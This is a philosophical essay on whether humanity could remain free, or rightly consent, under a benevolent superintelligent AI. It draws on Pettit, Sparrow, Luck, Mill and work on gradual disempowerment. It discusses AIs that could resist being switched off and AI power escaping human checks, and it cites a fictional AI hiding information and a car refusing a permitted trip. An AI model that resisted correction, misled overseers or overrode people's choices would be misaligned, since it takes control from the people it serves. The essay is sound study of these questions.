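Good parents also raise their children to leave. For Gopnik, the morality of being a parent is about turning someone who can't make their own decisions into someone who can. She adds in a column, *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, that children may then reject their parents' values, and that each generation needs this freedom because the world has changed since their parents were young. Hinton seems to expect less of us. In a slide described in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he said that AI should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

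Comparing people to a baby in its mother's care, as Hinton does, isn't necessarily contemptuous. Kittay has spent decades helping a daughter who will always need care to live as fully as she can, and that is not a failed version of raising a child to leave home. But an adult child would be a better comparison than a baby. A mother may still be wiser than her forty-year-old son and would rush to help if he fell ill, but she doesn't choose his clothes, and she keeps her opinion of his girlfriend to herself unless he asks. An AI could love people in that way too. The son would be less safe from his own mistakes than a baby is, but he would probably accept that in exchange for running his own life.

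### Whether anyone would be caring

Boran mainly objects that Hinton's proposal is sexist, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, adds that a maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton imagines, since many mothers grow attached to their babies only gradually. Hinton could answer much of this criticism by talking about parents instead of mothers, and about a lasting disposition instead of an instinct.

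He would find it harder to answer the philosopher Paul Thagard, whose doubts Boran also reports. Thagard argues that human mothers care because of chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. On this view, a machine can at best simulate caring. Boran adds that simulated caring doesn't guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change.

Thagard's doubt would be a serious objection to trusting any particular machine, but a truly benevolent AI would act for Ruth's good whatever it was made of. The doubt still matters if Ruth wants somebody to care about her. Kittay wrote in 1995 that who does the caring is often as important as the care itself. Ruth probably doesn't mind whether anybody loves her when the ship cleans the air, but she may mind very much when she can't sleep for grief, and then she would do better to go to her friend. If Thagard is right,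 the ship can keep handling the medicine and plumbing, but it should leave the comforting to people, who would also get practice at giving.

If he is wrong and the machines do have experiences, the carer's own interests matter too. In *Love's Labor*, quoted in First Things' *Embodied Caregiving*, Kittay wrote that people who mother infants must put off their own desires, "and even needs". But infants grow up, and Kittay also thought that society owed carers support in return. Hinton wants AI to put people before itself and never wish to stop. He also believes that some existing systems may already be conscious, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026), though many researchers dispute this. If a conscious AI were built as he wants, it would care without a break for people who never outgrow their dependence on it.

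Stuart Russell discussed this possibility with 80,000 Hours. He thinks people have to keep control of the machines, but said that if this meant inflicting unlimited suffering on beings with experiences, perhaps people could not go ahead at all. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested designing machines that would be extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences. Russell still objected, because we would not want to drug a human being into being a happy servant for ever. He said there were "no analogues" for the situation, though it was a bit like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves.

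Russell was talking about what people might do to the machines, but an analogue for the effect on people is just as hard to find. Children have parents who know better than they do, and the rich have servants who obey them, but nobody has yet been brought up by someone who obeyed them, was better than them at everything and would never leave.

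## Can people be free if a benevolent AI holds all the power?

Ruth's ship does what she asks, but it could refuse at any moment, and nobody aboard could make it obey. She goes where she likes and says what she thinks. Philosophers disagree about whether she is free.

She clearly has what the Oxford philosopher Isaiah Berlin called "negative liberty", meaning that nobody prevents her from doing what she wants. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), some writers in the second half of the twentieth century thought Berlin had overlooked a kind of unfreedom. Their model was the Roman slave with an easy-going master. Such a slave might do as he pleased for years and still be a slave, because his master could change his mind.

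### Pettit's three conditions

Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who has done most to revive this idea, calls the slave's condition domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other's choices.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing forces it to respect what the other thinks or wants.
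3. The other would otherwise be in a position to make those choices.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts force as interference, along with penalizing an option, threatening someone, and misleading them about what they can do. AUTO therefore interfered with the *Axiom*'s passengers when it hid the plant, though none of them noticed. "Arbitrary" here means unchecked, so a master's power is no less arbitrary if he always decides wisely.

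Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire employees for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time. The employees can speak freely only because the employer permits it, so by Pettit's standard they have latitude but not liberty.

He doesn't think every small power of this kind makes people unfree. He is concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, choosing one's company, moving house and managing one's own affairs. People need enough protection in these to look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test. It depends on people's reasons rather than their feelings, so a timid man doesn't fail it by cringing before someone who has no power over him. The inhabitants of Tegmark's "protector god" world feel free, but they would fail the test because a hidden AI can overrule them.

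People objected to kind rulers long before anyone imagined a benevolent AI. In a 1793 essay, Immanuel Kant called a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children the greatest despotism imaginable. Such subjects have to wait for the ruler to decide how they should be happy, and can only hope that he is kind enough to want them to be. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville described a vast, mild power that looks after people's safety and pleasures. He wrote that it would be like a father's power if it prepared people for adulthood, but that it tries to keep them in childhood for ever. He doubted that elections would help much, since citizens would stop being dependent only long enough to choose a master.

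Tocqueville worried mostly about what such a power does to people's character, so a ship that kept its passengers active and capable would partly satisfy him. Kant would still object, because he opposed the ruler's position itself, whatever happened to the subjects.

### Why Sparrow would refuse to be a pet

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told *Life* magazine in 1970 that once computers got control, people might never get it back. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, liked the idea. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes him as saying in 2015 that we want to be "the family pet".

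Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that Minsky's lucky outcome would be a disaster even if the owners were always kind. His argument, partly in the form that Luck gives it, runs as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that is able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, even if it never does so.
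4. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. Therefore people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it could resist it. In his view, a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. This would also apply to Tegmark's version, even though most of its subjects approve of it.

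He takes more seriously the suggestion that the AI could act like a civil service, asking people what they want and carrying it out. But he thinks a government's power has to be "hostage to reason". It must listen to citizens, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to stop it, by overthrowing it as a last resort. People who write about superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit it. If so, the AI would consult Ruth only because it chose to.

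Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He expects people to try to please the AI, as dogs and cats please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react. People might live this way under a moody boss, but a benevolent AI would not feed Ruth any better for flattering it. Sparrow adds that people could never be the equals of something so much cleverer. But Pettit's test concerns power, and Ruth could look a far cleverer person in the eye if that person had no power over her. The ship's intelligence makes her fail the test only because it gives the ship power that nobody can check.

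### An AI that does not want to interfere

Suppose the ship could lock Ruth in her cabin but has no wish to. It still meets all of Pettit's conditions for domination, since it is able to lock her in, nothing checks its power, and she would otherwise decide where she goes. Pettit compares people in her position to a horse whose rider leaves the reins loose. This case tests Sparrow's third premise, that unused power can dominate people.

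Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who both defend versions of negative liberty, deny this. They argue that a powerful person makes others less free only to the extent that he is likely to interfere with them. On their view, Ruth has lost no freedom if there is no chance that the ship will lock the door. Pettit replies that a slave could then make himself freer by flattering his master until the master left him alone, which seems absurd.

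That answer works well against human masters, who can be flattered, lose their tempers, fall into debt and die, leaving their slaves to someone worse. It works less well against a reliably benevolent AI, because Ruth doesn't have to grovel and has nothing to fear. She still lacks a free citizen's standing to insist on an open door instead of just finding it open. Someone who feels strongly about this will accept Sparrow's premise. But most of the horror people rightly feel at slavery comes from what masters actually did, so it is a poor guide to how bad the ship's unused power would be.

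### An AI that could never want to interfere

Engineers might instead build the AI so that it could never want to act against people. This tests the fourth premise's claim that a friendly superintelligence would have the capacity to interfere. Sparrow thinks such an AI would leave people free, unlike one that merely happens never to want to act against them. But he doubts that anyone could build it, or that something with hard limits on its desires would count as an agent. He also warns that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own, as AUTO's did.

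Luck is not convinced by the doubt about agency. He points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and that nobody thinks this makes them less capable of acting.

It is harder to say whether the AI would lack the capacity to interfere. If "capacity" means that it would succeed if it tried, it could still lock Ruth's door, and her freedom is no more secure in Pettit's sense than before. But Pettit thinks that someone who has the means to interfere without knowing it has no power of interference, because he is in no position to use them. An AI that could not form the wish to interfere would be in no position to use them either, so it seems reasonable to say that it does not dominate her.

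Whether people are free also depends on what the AI is unable to want. Williamson's humanoids could not want to harm anyone, but they could take away anything they considered dangerous. Pettit regards this as a clear case of domination, because they act on their own view of people's interests and discount everyone else's. To leave Ruth free, the AI would have to be incapable of overriding her judgement in matters of her basic liberties, so it could not stop her from drinking herself to death.

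Somebody would also have to choose these limits. If the engineers could still change them, Ruth would be under their power instead of the AI's. If the engineers had died and nobody else could change the limits, the limits would be like a constitution that no one can amend.

### An AI that people can dismiss

Now suppose the passengers can vote to overrule the AI or switch it off. If the vote really works, the AI's power is no longer arbitrary and Pettit's second condition is not met. This case tests the rest of the fourth premise, that nobody could hold a superintelligence in check. Sparrow mostly takes this claim from the literature he is criticising rather than arguing for it himself.

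In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) starts with central banks, which know more about money than the politicians who oversee them. Politicians can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor in public, appoint a new one or change the bank's mandate. If one of these checks is weak, another may still work. But they all depend on politicians being able to judge how well the bank is doing. If an AI were so far ahead of its overseers that they couldn't judge its work, all the checks would fail together, including any legal right to dismiss it.

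Rost describes three ways in which a superintelligence might come to accept being switched off:

- It values accepting correction.
- Its design makes resistance impossible, however clever it is.
- It isn't capable enough to resist.

If the AI values correction, the vote works because the AI lets it work, and Ruth again lives under an AI that could interfere but doesn't want to. Nobody has shown how to design an AI that is unable to resist, and someone would have to choose that design as well. An AI too weak to resist would hardly be superintelligent. So an AI that people can dismiss is really a third kind of ruler only if people have some power of their own to use against it.

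The vote would still be worth having. Soldiers in a democracy obey the government largely because they choose to, yet Pettit doesn't conclude that every citizen is a slave to the army. He thinks people can be secure enough without absolute protection, and that social norms or the fear of losing others' respect may be enough to restrain the powerful. But thousands of soldiers would have to agree before an army could take over, while a single AI would need nobody's agreement. Rost therefore suggests having several AIs that check each other. The passengers would then depend on the AIs never combining against them, which might be safer than depending on the goodwill of one.

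It also matters who holds the switch. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that an AI which obeys people gives unparalleled power to whoever commands it, and that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much. If only the captain can overrule the autopilot, Ruth no longer has to fear the ship, but she has good reason to try to please the captain. Pettit requires citizens to share control equally, so all the passengers would need an equal share in control of the switch.

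Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher at Berkeley, would probably think the captain worse than the ship. According to Pettit's reply to him, Kolodny believes that the more serious wrong is subordination, which means ranking below another person, and that only humans can subordinate each other. He accepts that being subject to an alien power can be objectionable, but less so. If he is right, giving a small group of people control over a benevolent AI could leave everyone else worse off than giving control to nobody. Many people do seem to find it easier to follow a timetable than to take orders from a neighbour. But this may not apply to a superintelligence that discussed philosophy with Ruth every evening, since it would be much more like a neighbour than a timetable is.

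### Luck and the problem of God

Luck agrees that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. He tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the AI. God would be at least as powerful, wise and good as any machine, and could intervene in human affairs at will, even if he never did. Nobody could overthrow him or face him as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many readers, including some who don't believe in God, to find that hard to accept.

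Some people would happily accept a benevolent AI holding all the power. But the American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in 1997 that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that. Hoping that such a being exists is also different from deciding to make one. Engineers would be to blame for an AI's power in a way that nobody would be for God's, and they would have to make the AI with much less evidence of its goodness than believers think they have of God's.

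For readers who do find the conclusion unwelcome, Luck recommends giving up Sparrow's first premise. He imagines a future in which an AI's gifts have made people decadent. Afraid of losing their comforts, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten them. If the AI cannot act against human interests, the attack goes ahead and people destroy or enslave all other sentient life. An AI that can act against human interests stops the attack. Luck thinks this second AI is obviously the better one to have, even though it dominates humanity.

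He concludes that people should want to be as free as possible while still leaving someone able to dominate them for the right reasons, which he calls optimal freedom. This wouldn't permit interference with every wrong. For example, he thinks it would be a mistake to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but right to stop one from burning a child with a cigarette. He also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power altogether would deprive the children of good care and intimacy.

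Luck's example shows that people should want someone to be able to stop an atrocity, but this supports much less power than the ship has. Stopping people from killing the aliens, who are third parties, is quite different from running people's lives for their own good. A police force can stop murders without controlling what everyone eats, and courts can hold it to account. The example of parents would support wider powers, but children grow up, and Luck says he is not arguing that adults are like children in the relevant way. If adults were like children in that way, they would have to accept something close to Geoffrey Hinton's proposal that AI should mother them.

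Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reject Luck's approach altogether. They call it highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. The second claim seems right, because people couldn't tell whether an AI they didn't understand was interfering for the right reasons. Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. He claims only that if it were, the lost freedom would not make it bad.

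The dispute is partly about how to define domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), theorists tend to agree that domination is power that is both unconstrained and unjust. Luck could have used that definition to say that an AI that held its power for good reasons would not dominate anyone. Pettit's definition leaves justice out, which makes it easier to show that the AI dominates people but harder to show that this is always wrong.

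### What freedom is worth in health and safety

Sparrow admits that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but says the benefits would have to be spectacular. Ending nearly all disease might qualify. It would be hard to blame a woman whose son is dying of leukaemia for accepting a cure from an AI-run ship that could lock her door but never does.

People already make bargains like this. For decades, migrant workers took jobs in the Gulf because the pay was much better than at home, even though sponsorship rules let employers decide whether they could change jobs or leave the country. Their choices show that people who badly need something will give up a lot of freedom to get it, though not that the bargain was fair, since they had few alternatives. Ruth needs very little, so she might reasonably refuse to live under the ship's power in return for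 an extra decade of life, though her great-grandmother would have been wise to accept the same power in return for clean water and antibiotics.

In Pettit's account, domination also comes in degrees, so people needn't choose between complete freedom and none. An AI could discover the cure, publish it and teach human doctors to use it, without having any say in where Ruth lives. But Rost explains how such limits might weaken. A parliament sees the AI manage one thing well and votes to let it manage another, and each such vote is democratic. A pandemic or a financial crash then gives the AI a reason to go beyond its mandate, and people are glad afterwards that it did. They could end up with the ship's bargain without having considered it as a whole, and may find they can't get the power back.

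### Whether states and markets do any better

Holding the ship to a standard that nothing else meets would be unfair. Pettit accepts that states constantly interfere with people through taxes and criminal law, but thinks citizens are still free if they share control over the state equally. Real states meet this condition only in part. Rost discusses the European Commission, which nobody elects directly, though national governments, the European Parliament and the courts can all check it. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to a law the Commission had proposed on collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, not because the parliaments were right. Rost also cites critics who say citizens have too little chance to contest what the EU does.

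Markets often do worse. The employer in Pettit's example fails the test, as does a landlord who can evict a family for complaining. Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* that basic liberties increasingly depend on AI systems, and that some innocent-looking systems already dominate citizens.

Most people would have less freedom to lose to the machines than Sparrow assumes. Pettit distinguishes domination by other citizens (horizontal) from domination by the state (vertical). The machines would have removed most horizontal domination on the ship, because nobody there needs a job or pays rent, and a wife can leave her husband without becoming poor. Luck notes that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the kind of republic he proposed.

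But the vertical kind would be nearly complete. A worker with a bad boss can look for another job, join a union or go to court, and a citizen with a bad government can sometimes vote it out. None of these remedies is reliable, but they don't all depend on the goodwill of the same party, as every remedy on the ship would. So how much freedom someone would lose by coming aboard depends on where she starts. A maid whose employer keeps her passport would be much freer on the ship in any sense she cared about, while a citizen of a well-run democracy with savings and a good union would give up protections that the ship could only imitate.

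## Could humanity rightly choose this future, and could it change its mind?

A maid whose employer keeps her passport has good reason to want a superintelligent AI to run the world, while a citizen with savings and a good union has good reason to refuse. There would be little to argue about if each could decide only for herself, but the AI would run the world for both of them and for everyone born afterwards.

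### The case for saying yes

Adults often let other people make decisions for them. A woman who has an operation lets strangers make her unconscious and cut her open, and for several hours she can't object to anything they do. We don't usually think the surgeon has taken away her autonomy, because she knew what she was agreeing to, agreed to only one operation, and will run her own life again when she wakes up. She might also give her brother power of attorney over her savings, and take it back if he misuses them.

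If she may trust her brother, she may presumably trust something wiser and kinder. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a web forum, argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand over control to an AI that shared their aims. The notes compare leaving big decisions to humans in a world with such an AI to leaving them to a ten-year-old.

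Refusing the care of superintelligent AI would also harm people. By United Nations estimates, nearly five million children die each year before they turn five, mostly from causes that doctors know how to prevent or treat. A parliament that refused this care to protect its citizens' autonomy would also be deciding for children like these. Even a refusal that looks private can hurt other people, since someone who insists on driving instead of using a driverless car also puts pedestrians at risk. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers did.

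This is a strong argument for accepting machine doctors and drivers, but a weaker one for accepting a machine government. A child with malaria needs drugs, and an AI could supply those without running her country. The argument for machine government is stronger when the AI needs political power to provide care, for example to overrule a corrupt minister who sells the child's drugs.

### Signing away the power to decide

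In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person may not sell himself into slavery, even willingly. Other people normally leave his choices alone out of respect for his liberty, but that reason no longer applies when he chooses to give up his liberty for ever. Freedom, Mill wrote, can't require that someone be "free not to be free". He added that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept limits on their freedom, but not to give it up altogether.

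The patient and the woman with the brother both pass Mill's test, because they get their power back. Voting to put humanity under an AI's care permanently would probably fail the test, however kind the AI was, but a ten-year arrangement might pass it if people could really end the arrangement afterwards.

Mill's argument looks odd coming from him, since he usually opposed restricting adults for their own good. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, avoided this problem by suggesting that courts can refuse to enforce a slavery contract because they can't be sure enough that anyone really wants to be a slave for life. The same doubt applies to someone who votes for permanent care. Few people can predict what they will want over the next ten years, and she would have to do so for the next several centuries.

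Krook goes further than Mill and claims that no reward can make up for losing one's autonomy. He recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by saying their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy. But Douglass was correcting a false claim about slaves, and his answer doesn't show that Ruth is secretly miserable. If she is happy and the arrangement is still wrong, something other than unhappiness must make it wrong.

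Krook also compares life under a benevolent AI to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives someone else control over an adult's money and life choices. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father in charge. Krook thinks an AI could justify doing this to all of humanity because people would make worse decisions than it would. This is the wrong test, because a court is supposed to ask whether a person can manage her own life, not whether someone else would manage it better. If the second question decided the matter, nearly everyone would need a guardian, because nearly everyone knows someone with better judgment.

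### People who never agreed

Suppose 80 per cent of humanity votes to live under the AI's care. The other 20 per cent have not agreed to it. Democratic states often impose majority decisions on people who voted against them, and usually defend this on the grounds that the losers had an equal vote and can try again at the next election. That defence works only if there will be a next election and winning it would change something.

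Governments sometimes say that people consent by staying. In 1748, David Hume answered this argument with an example that also fits the *Axiom*. He imagined a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume thought it would be absurd to say that this man accepts the captain's authority by remaining on board. Ruth was born on her ship, and her staying would count as consent only if she could live somewhere else and had the skills and money to do so.

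Nobody can ask people who don't exist yet whether they want this future. Parents choose a country, a language and often a religion for their children, and most children don't resent it. But those children can later emigrate or lose their faith, while nobody could leave if one AI ran the whole world.

Her complaint runs into a famous puzzle, which Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Ruth grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If her great-grandparents had voted against the AI, they would have had different jobs, met different people, or at least conceived their children in different months. After a few generations, hardly anybody alive in one future would have existed in the other. So a defender of the vote can argue:

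1. A choice wrongs someone only if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. If people had refused the AI, Ruth would never have existed.
3. Her life is well worth living, so the choice did not make her worse off.
4. Therefore the choice did not wrong her.

Most philosophers who dislike the conclusion dispute the first step. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child because a rich man will pay them to hand it over as his slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would never have been born without the contract. Most people still think the couple did something terrible. If they are right, parents can wrong a child by creating it in a position nobody should be in, even if it would otherwise never have existed. Someone who thinks an unchecked ruler always wrongs the people under it could say the same about Ruth.

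Parfit suggested another solution, in which one future can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person. If the same number of people would live in either future, the one whose people are worse off is worse. Voters should then ask which future contains the better lives, without worrying about who could complain afterwards. If the numbers differ, it is much harder to say what voters should do, and Parfit never found a theory of such cases that satisfied him.

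The puzzle also makes it harder to blame people who refuse. A boy who dies of malaria in 2150, in a world that refused the machines, would not have existed in a world that accepted them. So the puzzle doesn't help either side much. But it doesn't excuse anything the AI does to Ruth after her conception. If the AI raises her never to want to leave, it does so to a particular child it could have raised differently.

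### What people say they want

In December 2025, Ramamurti published *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, a poll in which 12,000 Americans imagined robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Sixty-seven per cent said people need jobs for purpose and dignity, the figure Chan and colleagues quote at the start of their review. Young people and non-voters were keener than others on being free to pursue their interests, but even among them fewer than 30 per cent saw it as a good thing. Most groups preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, though middle-aged people were about evenly split. The most common answer to who should own the machines was an equal share for every citizen.

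These predictions come from people who grew up expecting to work. People may be bad at making such predictions, since most American retirees are satisfied without a job.

The same polling firm asked more directly about superintelligence in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), where 69 per cent of Americans expected an AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful to people and 17 per cent expected it to be mostly beneficial. Small changes in wording greatly affected how optimistic people sounded. When the firm asked about the "future development" of AI, 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic. When it asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic.

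*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, attacks the firm's report as a Democratic Party messaging document because its last slide measures which messages win votes for Democrats. That is a good reason to be careful with the firm's commentary, but other pollsters have found similar pessimism, at least about work. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of American adults expect AI to mean fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. In Britain, King’s College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that six in ten people think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, and one in five think it will cause civil unrest.

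People seem to expect AI to take mainly other people's jobs. Rasmussen Reports' *Just 23% Think Artificial Intelligence Could Do Their Job* (2025) found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI would probably be doing most of the country's jobs in 25 years.

The limits people would put on AI depend heavily on what the pollster asks them to picture. According to Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026), 70 per cent of those surveyed would stop the development of AI that could eliminate a lot of jobs. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) describes people who would let AI take 58 per cent of jobs if it became faster, cheaper and more capable, but who firmly oppose giving it jobs that involve care and trust. Someone thinking about her own wages may well answer differently from someone thinking about the price of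 getting her tax return done.

None of these polls asked about an AI that people knew to be benevolent, so someone who expects superintelligence to be harmful might still accept one that wasn't. Americans and Britons also make up only about a twentieth of humanity, and most of the people who would gain the most from free medicine live elsewhere.

### How it could happen without a decision

Seventy per cent of the people in one survey would have stopped AI that threatened many jobs, but they have no direct way to do so. Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* explains how humanity could end up under the care of machines, or neglected by them, without anybody choosing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because these systems could not run without human participation.

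A firm that replaces its staff with better and cheaper AI can undersell firms that don't. Firms replace their managers next, because an AI decides faster. Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages, and they bargain for more by threatening to stop work. When nobody needs their labour, they lose both their wages and this bargaining power.

In culture, AI takes over the writing of songs, news and political arguments, and some of people's friends are AIs. Until now, customs that stopped people from working or feeding their families tended to die out along with the groups that followed them. AI could keep producing material for such customs however badly their followers were doing.

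A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has an interest in keeping them healthy, educated and fairly content. If machines produce the wealth, fight the wars and run the offices, the government has much less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Politicians may still pass laws, but they ask an AI which ones to pass, how to draft them and what they mean. Officials might come to see human judgement as an inefficiency or a security risk.

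Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues' conference version, *Position*, describes how the pressures on each system "bleed into the others". Voters might demand a law to protect jobs, but the firms that profit from replacing workers have more money every year to lobby against it and persuade voters they don't need it. A country that insists on human generals as a matter of principle may lose to one that doesn't. In the end, people lose all their leverage without anyone having intended it.

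The forum notes raise the best-known objection to this account, which is that somebody has to own the machines. If AI earns all the money, the money goes to its human owners. Even if AIs were paid wages, competition from easily made copies would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The notes make a similar point about culture, arguing that even if machines produce everything, people with money will choose what to buy and will tend to copy neighbours who are visibly flourishing.

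The writer can't see how the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power if each could ask a truthful superintelligence where things were heading. They are few enough to strike a deal. The writer guesses that all of humanity losing power after engineers solve the alignment problem is about a tenth as likely as a few people seizing nearly all power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

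These objections work well against the claim that everyone would lose power, but they reassure Ruth very little, because she isn't one of those few dozen people. An AI that faithfully serves a company may not serve her interests. Even if she owned shares, she would depend on courts and police, by then largely automated, to make the company pay her.

The notes also argue that a slow process gives people time to notice it and respond, with AI's help. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter thinks that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. It would certainly help, but people would still have to agree on what to correct.

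*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds the process up but none that slows it down, such as resistance. The paper cites Alex Roland, a historian of war, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People also respond to what they think is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of superintelligence might therefore lead to bans, mass protests or serious conflict before any superintelligence exists.

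This is a good reason to doubt that the process is inevitable. But people who resisted new technologies in the past could usually withhold something, such as their labour, their taxes or their willingness to fight. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this leverage weakens year by year, so late resistance may fail even if nearly everyone joins in.

Competition is the main pressure in their account. Krook describes a route on which people get tired of deciding, though the AI is benevolent throughout. He notes that users of dating apps are bored with choosing between profiles, so Bumble is exploring chatbots that would go on dates with each other and report who is compatible. In one study he cites, 23.1 per cent of students had ChatGPT draft their assignments. He then imagines a self-driving car whose only aim is to prevent harm, and which refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday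 party on a rainy night. Krook thinks that as AI becomes much cleverer than people, it will seem illogical to decide anything for oneself and get a worse result.

This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing can make up for lost autonomy. If autonomy is worth that much, a woman who chooses her own husband, even a slightly worse one, has not got a worse result. His examples also show that people limit which matters they will take AI advice on. In another survey he cites, people were willing to take a chatbot's advice on property, tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not on divorce.

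He could reply that people lose very little autonomy by handing over any one small decision, so it makes sense to hand over each one, and they notice the total loss only when it is large. This seems right, and it is also why such a drift would not amount to consent. The patient agreed to a particular operation, but someone who lets an AI choose her dinners, her job and her husband over thirty years has agreed only to each choice separately, and was never asked whether she wanted to hand over so much of her life.

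A benevolent AI could ask people whether they wanted this future. It would see where they were heading long before they did, and it could refuse to take on more responsibility until they had discussed it. But a superintelligence could probably get any answer it liked by choosing how to word the question, and even an honest one might not know how to avoid influencing the result. People would do better to write the question themselves, and to ask it while they could still manage without the AI if the answer was no.

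### Keeping a way back

Humanity has never lived under a superintelligence and would probably get something wrong on the first attempt. If it could not correct the mistake, some philosophers would call the result an existential catastrophe, even if everyone was comfortable.

One safeguard is a trial period. People could accept the AI's care for twenty years and then vote on whether to continue. Williamson's humanoids also offered a free trial, which made their permanent service easier to sell. A one-year trial would teach people little about boredom, skill or how children turn out, while a fifty-year trial would teach them a great deal. But after fifty years, many voters would have adapted to the AI's care and known nothing else. People would also be worse at running things themselves, because many of those who knew how would have retired or died. A trial therefore has to keep training enough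 people to take over if voters decide to end it.

The default when nobody votes also matters. In a letter to James Madison in 1789, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution should lapse after nineteen years, since by then most of the adults alive when it was made would be dead. If the AI's mandate lapsed this way, it would continue only if people chose it again. But an abrupt end to machine medicine would kill patients, and nobody can vote freely under that threat, so the care would have to wind down over many years. Britain took more than three and a half years to leave the European Union after voting to go, even though it had kept its own parliament, courts and army. Jefferson's reasoning would also fail if people lived for centuries, because the founding generation could keep outvoting its descendants.

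People could instead reserve certain powers from the start. The AI might run the hospitals and power stations while humans alone decided what aims it should have, who could have children, and whether to end the arrangement. People would sometimes decide badly, and others would suffer for it. They could sensibly reserve questions that are mostly about values and leave technical ones, such as the dose of an anaesthetic, to the AI. But many decisions involve both values and technical knowledge, such as how much to spend on keeping very old people alive, where a wrong answer would kill people.

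Reserved powers also weaken if nobody uses them. British monarchs can in theory refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since 1708, and a king who tried it now would cause a crisis. If the passengers wanted to keep the power to overrule the ship, they would need to use it now and then, sometimes even when the ship was right.

The last safeguard is to let some communities accept the machines' care while others live without it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book that contains the experience machine, Nozick argued that no single way of life would suit everybody, and that the best society would let people form many kinds of communities and leave any they disliked. The Amish already live a little like this. Each community decides which technology to allow, and those who grow up in it choose as adults whether to be baptised into the church.

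Such communities would give dissenters somewhere to go. Their members would keep up the skills of farming, nursing and governing, and everyone could see how people fare without the AI.

But even outside the AI's care, the farmers would live next to something that could overrun them within hours, and they would depend on its goodwill or on whatever held it in check. Someone, most likely the AI, would also have to inspect the communities to make sure that none built a weapon or a hostile superintelligence. And if young people kept leaving for the comforts of life under the AI, the farms could empty within a few generations even if nobody forced them to close.

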